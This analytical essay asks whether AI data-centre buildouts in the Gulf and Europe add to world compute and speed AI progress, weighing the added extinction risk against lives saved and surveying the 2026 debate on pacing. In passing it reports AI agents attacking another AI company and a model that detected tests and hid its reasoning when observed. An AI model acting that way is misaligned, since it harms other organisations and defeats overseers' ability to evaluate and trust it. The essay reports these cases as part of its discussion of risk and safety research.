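The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025 as the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. Its first 200 MW were almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

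The other 4 GW are still only planned. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it because of the war. The Reuters report, published in the Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes a likely network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

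In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The deal reportedly allows it 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and the first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. In July the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI, to bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The two Emirati companies will lose this permission on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

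Humain's latest Nvidia order covers about 6,000 Blackwell chips in 14 MW of capacity and 21,000 Rubin chips in 70 MW, or 2.3 kW per Blackwell chip and 3.3 kW per Rubin chip. At those rates, the annual quota of 500,000 chips would fill 1.2 to 1.7 GW, so filling 5 GW would take the whole quota for three to four years. The July rule may have made the quota irrelevant for companies that no longer need licences.

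Humain has raised its targets. It earlier planned 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034, according to Marks's *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute. By October 2026 it was aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

The projects under way are much smaller. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that contractors are building 100 MW at Neom, on the Red Sea, which should open in stages from the end of 2027. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh. The Nvidia order totals 84 MW, or 5% of the 1.7 GW target for 2027. To reach that target, Humain would have to place very large orders with its other suppliers, which include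 AMD. Its chips still need American licences, because the July rule covers only the UAE. The first approvals, in late 2025, came with strict security and reporting conditions.

### Power and money

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that the region can power chips that the United States can't. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes slow American permitting and grid bottlenecks as pressure to put compute abroad. In 2024, the newsletter Transformer reported the same argument from Tim Fist, who co-wrote a study for the Institute for Progress. The study projected that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only about 30 GW. Fist thought the UAE and Saudi Arabia would be good at building power plants fast because they had done it before.

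He may be right about the Gulf, but the American limit looks looser than it did in 2024. Developers in the United States are adding about 20 GW of data centres in 2026, partly powered by their own generators. The Gulf doesn't have 5 GW of spare power either. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the country would have to build much of the supply first.

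Low electricity prices matter less than speed. Saudi Arabia charges cloud operators 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while American industry pays about 9 cents. Marks cites a Saudi research centre's estimate that the lower price cuts the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%, but that estimate presumably excludes the cost of the chips. For a chip that draws 2 kW, the difference is about 8 cents an hour, or 2% of what a Blackwell chip rented for in April. A tenant could choose Riyadh over Virginia to save 2%, but hardly anyone would buy extra chips because of it.

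The region's money is a better argument. Gulf states sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, and their sovereign funds manage over $5 trillion (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $150 billion, about half the 2024 outflow.

However, some of this money was going into AI anyway. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has pledged tens of billions of dollars to American data centres and, with partners, bought an American operator with 5 GW of capacity. Gulf funds are also reportedly discussing a share in a $20 to 30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A campus in Abu Dhabi adds to the AI industry's capital if a fund pays for it by selling its government bonds, but not if the fund uses money it would have spent on a campus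 in Texas.

In Saudi Arabia, a state infrastructure fund has agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $290 million will help buy chips for 25 MW, and about $370 million will pay for substations and grid connections that can serve up to 1 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The state can therefore offer many powered sites for what a small number of chips would cost. Humain's chief executive also wants to depend less on shareholders' money, so tenants and outside investors may have to pay for most of the chips.

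### The GAIN AI Act and the same chips

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in 2025 that because supply was limited, every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States couldn't use (ARI's *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision*). He was supporting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority.

The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of its annual defence legislation. It would have required chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before exporting, and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Reports differ on which countries it covered. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* interpreted the first draft as covering sales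 to allies, which would have included the Gulf. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes a measure covering China and other countries under an arms embargo. That version would not have affected the Abu Dhabi campus, since the UAE is a major defence partner of the United States.

In December 2025 lawmakers kept the bill out of the final defence act. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes that members of both chambers had introduced standalone versions that autumn. These lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. US export policy towards the UAE has since loosened, with the licence-free exports of July 2026.

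Nvidia responded to the bill by saying, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes this along with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. That was easier to believe in 2025, when even Microsoft, which supported the bill, had chips in the autumn that it couldn't plug in. A year later, memory is scarce and even old chips rent for more than they did then.

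Nvidia's statement could also be true even if Gulf sales divert chips from American customers. A company that sells everything it makes can deliver each American order on the agreed date, but an American customer who orders after Abu Dhabi gets a later date.

The two sides were arguing about America's share, not the world total. If Carson is right that chips are scarce, a priority rule moves them from Abu Dhabi to Texas without changing the world total. Chips in Abu Dhabi could also remain under American control, since G42 would get only a fifth of the reported quota and American cloud companies would presumably run much of the rest.

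### Who would use the capacity

Marks doubts that the Gulf can find enough customers. He writes that the leading American laboratories have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, leaving only marginal training runs for other providers. The laboratories would also have to worry about whose law applies to a model trained in Saudi Arabia, and whether a later American government would still approve. Running finished models for businesses is a larger market, but there the Gulf competes with Virginia, Dublin and Singapore.

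The point about commitments is convincing for sites that open in 2026 and 2027. It is weaker for most of the planned capacity, which will open after those contracts start to run out. A contract with Microsoft or Amazon also doesn't always commit the customer to a particular country, and both companies operate in the Gulf. Dublin and Singapore have spent years restricting new data centres, so they compete less with the Gulf than Virginia does.

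The tenants so far are mixed. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, and serving users from there would free some of its American chips for research. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Neom, and an unnamed American client would get 50 MW of Humain's Nvidia order, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports. Marks thought Chinese developers would be the most natural customers because they are short of compute, but in November 2026 the United States restricted their use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. One of them, Moonshot AI, has already cancelled a $150 million lease, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

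### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran responded to the American and Israeli strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

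There seems to be no public record of how much work Amazon's customers moved, where they moved it or how quickly. The long disruption suggests that Amazon couldn't easily replace the capacity locally, but customers may still have been able to move their work elsewhere. A company with users worldwide could have switched to a data centre in Europe, while a local bank that has to keep its records in the country had fewer options.

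The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reports that the developer Pure Data Center Group paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, and that a lawyer who works on such deals said decisions were taking longer. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything* cites a Morgan Stanley analyst who thought the large cloud companies could divert projects to South-East Asia, Japan and Australia, but also the consultancy Control Risks, which saw no slowdown.

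State-backed projects mostly carried on. Humain raised its 2030 target during the war, and at the end of August Amazon still planned to open its Saudi cloud region this year (Combs 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*). Private developers had more reason to leave, but it isn't yet known whether they have built the same capacity in Asia. Thailand has stopped approving data centres and Malaysia is short of power, so Japan and Australia look like more realistic alternatives.

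The attacks are an imperfect test of how replaceable a region is, because drones can destroy chips that would simply have gone to another site if a permit had been refused. If chips are scarce, destroyed ones can't be replaced until factories make more, even if Japan has empty buildings to house them. Paused projects are a better test. If Pure installs the chips meant for the Gulf in Japan a few months later, the Gulf site was easy to replace and would have added little to AI progress.

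### Five gigawatts with chips scarce or power scarce

The market model can handle a region that opens R gigawatts of sites and pays to fill only part of them, B gigawatts. The separate effects of sites and buyers add up, so the world gains

x = (sR + dB)/(s + c + d).

Suppose the UAE opens all 5 GW and state money pays to fill 1 GW, in line with G42's one-fifth share of the quota. Tenants fill the rest with chips from the common supply. With the earlier slopes for scarce chips (s = 1, c = 8, d = 1), the gain is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6 GW. With the slopes for scarce power (s = 7, c = 2, d = 1), it is (35 + 1)/10 = 3.6 GW.

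| | Chips scarce | Power scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Additional share | 12% | 72% |
| World gains | 0.6 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Increase on 373 GW in 2031 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Time shift if compute drives better methods | 1 day | 6 days |
| Time shift if methods improve 3x a year regardless | Under half a day | 2 days |
| Gain over five years | 3 gigawatt-years | 18 gigawatt-years |
| Same, after one six-month shutdown | 0.5 gigawatt-years | 15.5 gigawatt-years |

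The time shifts are based on computing power growing 1.75-fold a year, the rate that follows from Europe 2031's forecast for 2031. In the last row, an attack closes the whole campus for six months, which loses 2.5 gigawatt-years. If chips are scarce, one such shutdown cancels most of the gain, since nearly all of the chips would otherwise have been running somewhere safer. Spreading the campus over many sites makes a complete shutdown less likely, but probably raises the cost and delays the opening.

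Per gigawatt, these results are close to the European ones, where 35 GW with a 70% additional share brought progress forward by 41 days. The real effects could differ because the Gulf may open its sites sooner. At the end of 2026, when the world will have roughly 60 GW of AI capacity, one fully additional gigawatt would bring progress forward by about five days, compared with just under two days in 2031. But only 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus is close to opening, and even if all of it were additional, it would bring progress forward by only about one day.

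State money adds only 0.1 GW in either column, because private customers are already waiting for chips. But in a slump, when private demand was weak and chipmakers had spare capacity (1, 2, 7), a campus that the state filled entirely would add 4 GW, compared with 0.5 GW for one that waited for tenants. Gulf funds could afford this more easily than the European Union, whose gigafactory programme has at most €10 billion of public money, although a long war might change the funds' priorities.

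The Gulf estimate also depends more on US export decisions. If the United States stops exporting chips to the Gulf while chips are scarce, other sites will use them, and the world loses at most 0.6 GW. If it stops the exports while power is scarce, many of those chips have nowhere else to run, and the world loses up to 3.6 GW. G42's licence-free status ends in April 2027, well before most of the 5 GW could open.

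## What the estimate implies for risks and benefits

If a buildout brings AI capabilities forward, it also brings forward their benefits and harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also fears that developers will lose control of AI systems and that people will misuse them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. *Europe 2031* adds the danger of extreme concentration of power. If these capabilities arrive earlier, there is also less time to prepare for their effects.

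The benefits may arrive more slowly than the capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, but estimate that adoption is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* also describes slow adoption by mainstream businesses. A drug that AI designs 18 days earlier still has to go through trials and approval. Misuse doesn't need wide adoption, since one capable attacker is enough. But security teams can also start using a new model quickly.

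### When earlier arrival adds risk

If a buildout causes AI to reach some dangerous level 18 days early, the effect on risk depends on how regulators and safety researchers prepare. If they prepare at a fixed rate per month, they have 18 fewer days to get ready, and the total risk rises. If they can only prepare by studying the newest models, their work also starts 18 days early, so the world is as well prepared as it would have been without the buildout.

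Regulation mostly takes a fixed amount of time, however fast AI advances. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. But incidents can speed up the response. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei decided that the industry had to slow down, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. More capable models cause more alarming incidents, so this kind of response partly keeps pace with capabilities.

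The effect on safety research is also mixed. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Some safety work has to wait for capable models, but stronger models can also be harder to study. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

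Extra compute can also help safety research directly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a laboratory that puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. If a buildout gives that laboratory 3% more compute and it keeps the same proportions, both kinds of research speed up, and the laboratory reaches each capability level with about as much safety knowledge as before. But if safety research depends mainly on people rather than chips, it falls behind capability research.

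Going faster can even reduce risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving up to a new capability level from the danger of each month spent at that level. A slower laboratory knows more when it reaches each level but is exposed to the second danger for longer. If researchers learn nothing in the extra months, slowing down only adds exposure, unless the laboratory catches up later. A buildout would reduce this exposure only slightly, because the world would pass through the capability levels of 2030 and 2031 a few weeks faster in total, then spend about as long at each later level as it would have without the buildout.

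The effect on risk depends mainly on how much people learn in a month and whether they would have learned it anyway. Amodei evidently thinks they learn a lot, since he writes that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

### Weighing a 45-day shift

The middle estimate for a European buildout was 45 days when measured in gigawatts. To weigh that against the benefits, suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI kills everyone, and that 18 more months of preparation would halve it. Suppose also that all preparation runs by the calendar. Losing 45 days then multiplies the risk by

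2^(45/548) ≈ 1.059,

where 548 is the number of days in 18 months. The risk rises from 10% to about 10.6%. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 47 million lives.

On the other side, about 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it 45 days earlier saves

60 million × 10% × 45/365 ≈ 740,000 lives.

On these assumptions the harm is about 60 times the benefit. But the assumptions are only illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal with them. The two sides balance when the starting risk is one of the following:

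| Share of preparation that runs by the calendar | AI prevents a tenth of deaths | AI prevents half of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| A tenth of it | 1.6% | 8% |

A reader should want AI later if they put the risk above the figure in the relevant cell, and sooner if they put it below. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would favour speed in every cell. The example counts only deaths among people alive today. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse, while counting economic growth, or other disasters that AI might prevent, would add to the benefits.

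For small shifts, harm and benefit are both proportional to the size of the shift. Correcting for growth in computing power shortens the shift to 18 days, which lowers the increase in risk from 0.59 to 0.23 percentage points and the benefit to about 300,000 lives. The expected harm is still about 60 times the benefit. Additionality therefore changes the size of a buildout's effect through AI progress, but not whether that effect is harmful or beneficial.

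For comparison, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). A 45-day shift in the whole world's progress is about as long, but it is a larger change because Anthropic's rivals can carry on while it waits.

Some critics consider delays of this size trivial. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI starts to improve itself, so the waits would total 84 days. Anyone who agrees with him that 84 days of delay is far too little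 to make AI safe can still object to 18 days of acceleration, but shouldn't call it decisive.

### What each side can consistently claim

A proponent who denies that a buildout speeds up AI because it adds nothing to the world's compute can't also claim that it will bring the world new medicines sooner, since those would come from the extra compute too. A critic who blames a buildout for accelerating AI has to show that some of the capacity is additional, or at least that it would move chips to frontier laboratories from buyers who would have used them for something else.

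Europe 2031 mostly passes this test, because the benefits it promises are for Europe. The exception is its footnote on time to power, since powering data centres sooner in Europe would give the world a head start too. The Future Society suggests that time to power may be the main economic reason for companies to build in Europe. A government that advertises quick power connections to investors is claiming a head start, so it can't deny that head start when asked about the risks.

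The argument about democracies is harder to reconcile with a fixed world total. The Future Society reports that proponents claim American expansion is running into limits on power and permits, so the real choice is between Europe and the Gulf. These proponents also say a European buildout would help democracies keep their lead. If American sites are that scarce, some of the European capacity is additional and AI speeds up. If chips are the limit instead, Europe takes most of them from another democracy. On Europe 2031's figures, democracies' combined lead would then grow only by the 1.5 percentage points that China loses, plus whatever Europe takes from the Gulf.

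### Effects that depend on where the chips are

Moving chips from Virginia to Norway can affect safety even if the world total doesn't change, partly for legal reasons. The EU's AI Act covers models that companies place on the European market. Hosting or training the models in Europe might give future laws a firmer basis, according to The Future Society. It would also let governments attach safety conditions to the data centre itself and require operators to check who their customers are.

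However, American law would still apply to much of what runs there. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off non-American users from its two most capable models, days after the company had released them. Because the order applied to access to the models, a data centre in France would not by itself have exempted French users, though it might have given France something to bargain with. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the US government license remote access to American technology.

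Security could easily get worse. Each new site that holds a frontier model's weights is another place to steal them from, and a thief gets the model without paying to train it. Protecting the weights takes a lot of work even for a leading developer. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A rapid buildout with many new operators would need the same standard of security at every site running frontier models.

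Proponents also hope that spreading compute across democracies will let more independent people notice dangerous developments. This depends on who controls the chips. If American companies run the European sites, the same few executives will decide what to train, and power will stay about as concentrated as before. Publicly owned sites would spread control more, but the gigafactories would be only a small part of a 35 GW buildout.

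Europe could get one of the safety benefits without a buildout. Independent auditors need close access to frontier models, but developers refuse it because they fear theft. A secure enclave would let auditors examine a model without its weights leaving a protected area. The Future Society estimates that such an enclave would need tens to low hundreds of GPUs. At 2 kW each, 200 GPUs need 0.4 MW, and a 35 GW buildout is almost 90,000 times that. A large buildout might still make developers more willing to cooperate, since the weights would already be in Europe.

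The last effect is on rivalry between regions. RAND Europe (2025) advised the EU to make itself indispensable by building AI infrastructure, so that it can negotiate continued access to compute and frontier models. It also recommended setting targets as a percentage of the world's compute. Such a target rises whenever other regions build. To keep a 15% share, Europe would have to add almost 18 GW for every 100 GW that opens elsewhere. If several regions set targets that add up to more than 100%, they can't all succeed, and each has a reason to keep building.

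### A stronger Europe and the race

Juijn and his co-authors see a serious chance that AI goes badly wrong, in the worst case causing human extinction, and they argue that a stronger Europe would make this less likely "on the current margin". They point to Europe's record of defending fundamental rights and to the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which they support. They think a weak Europe can't do anything about AI risks, however good its intentions. There is some evidence for this, since the US government threatened tariffs when the European Commission enforced its digital laws against American companies.

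The counterargument is that a region with hundreds of billions of euros in data centres would find it harder to support a slowdown. Its tax revenue would depend on heavy use of the data centres, and its American partners would lobby against any limit on that use. Officials who spend five years securing chips and grid connections would also have less time to work on an international agreement.

Anthropic's own strategy raises the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company at the frontier can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that the safety standards Anthropic sets are still far too low. Because Europe would mostly host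 other companies' models, it would have less direct influence than Anthropic on the pace of progress, and less influence on how those companies train their models.

In the worked example, with an 18-day shift and a starting risk of 10%, the buildout adds 0.23 percentage points of risk. A stronger Europe would offset that if it reduced the total risk by a little over 2%, for example from 10.23% back to 10%. That is a modest requirement if European rules affect how all the leading companies behave, but too much to expect if Europe ends up with American data centres that it is afraid to regulate. The political effects of a buildout, which may raise or lower risk, could therefore easily matter more than the acceleration, though they are harder to estimate.

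### "Someone else will build it anyway"

A minister could defend a buildout by saying that if Europe doesn't open the data centres, Texas will. Bernard Williams discusses this type of excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in chemical and biological weapons research. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will get the job. If only the consequences count, he should accept. Williams thinks this leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

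The excuse contains a factual claim, which is true only of the displaced share of a buildout.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejects the moral claim that nobody is responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. He describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, and that the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

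For data centres, that group could include most of the regions bidding for chips. No one region can slow AI much by withdrawing, but all of them together could. Parfit's reasoning also applies to benefits. If faster AI turns out well, the regions share the credit. Joint responsibility therefore means no region can treat its own part as zero, but it doesn't settle whether building is wrong.

There is also a good practical reply to the excuse that others would build anyway. Each builder can use it only because the others are making the same calculation, so it is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to build. 80,000 Hours describes this among AI companies, where a developer that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to be the first to do so. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor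 released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

The factual claim can also be wrong because developers who are behind learn from those ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they slow down too.

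The time-shift formula supports part of this argument. At today's growth in computing power, a developer that gave up 30% of its compute would fall back by

ln(1/0.7) ÷ ln(3.1) ≈ 0.32 years,

or just under four months. That would use up more than half of the American lead, but not all of it, even if Chinese developers kept their present speed.

None of this settles what a single region should do if the others refuse to cooperate. By holding back, it would prevent only the additional share of the progress from its buildout, which may be close to zero while chips are scarce. Williams would say that the region may still have reason to refuse to build. Someone who cares only about results would try to change what the others do.

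### The 2026 debate on pacing

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take the letter seriously but note that slowing AI also delays cures and other benefits. They recommend policies that would make a slowdown possible later and do little harm if the signatories' fears prove exaggerated.

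Amodei followed his September essay with a second on 30 November, which proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It says OpenAI's own pause in September put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and calls for standards that would apply to every laboratory.

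Governments have been less willing to slow AI down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Others think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

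According to Diario TI, Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements in safety, rather than limit compute. Europe could still build as many data centres as it liked under such a rule. The extra compute would help developers reach each threshold sooner, but they would then have to wait for safety to improve enough. The time shift from a buildout would therefore shrink towards zero, unless the extra compute also sped up the safety work. No such law exists yet, so an estimate for 2031 should treat it as one possible future.

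A cap on compute would affect buildouts much more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers limiting the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. It warns that a crude quota would raise prices and hurt users who already struggle to afford compute. Under a worldwide quota, a new region couldn't increase the total number of chips, but it could still power idle ones.

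### Holding back now and a sudden jump later

Some people who worry about AI still oppose slowing it down, because they expect progress to jump when the restriction ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explained the argument in 2023. During a pause on large training runs, chips keep getting better and cheaper. When the pause ends, developers use all of the accumulated hardware (the "compute overhang") at once, and people face a sudden leap in capability instead of a series of small steps.

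*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that the jump isn't always harmful. In its model, a laboratory that pauses comes back with more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces its exposure there. Even a pause in which researchers learn nothing can therefore lower the total risk. This holds only if the pause begins before about month 13 of the modelled period, because after that the added exposure while waiting is greater than the later reduction. But the model treats faster passage as a benefit, while the usual worry is that people can't adapt at that speed.

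The overhang argument applies to pauses in training. It is a weak reason to build data centres, because if nobody builds them or orders the chips, there is no stock of hardware to use all at once. If a pause in training came after a buildout, the buildout would make the overhang larger. After a one-year pause at today's growth, developers would return to about three times as much computing power. A European buildout would have added about 3% to that in 2031 if 30% of its capacity were additional.

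A better version of the argument is that if researchers keep finding better algorithms while hardware is restricted, each chip can do more when the restriction ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, each chip could do 243 times as much after five years, though probably less if researchers have too few chips for experiments. The proposed agreement would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware, though the paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

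Developers could also jump without any new chips, by renting capacity from other users. That possibility exists whether or not Europe builds anything.

A jump in compute would be more dangerous if capabilities jumped with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the arguments for sudden leaps in capabilities and finds most of them weak, since general capabilities have tended to improve smoothly. It gives the most weight to threshold effects, where a new level of reasoning might unlock several abilities together. Smooth improvement is reassuring when compute also grows smoothly, but tripling compute in a few weeks could still quickly produce a large change in capabilities.

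The proposed agreement also includes an argument against building now and pausing later. Nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous, so a government that waits for clear signs could act only after AI has passed that level. This is a reason to set limits early if the risk is high. It is a weaker argument against building data centres in one region, because that region's restraint barely changes when the world reaches the dangerous level unless others join in.
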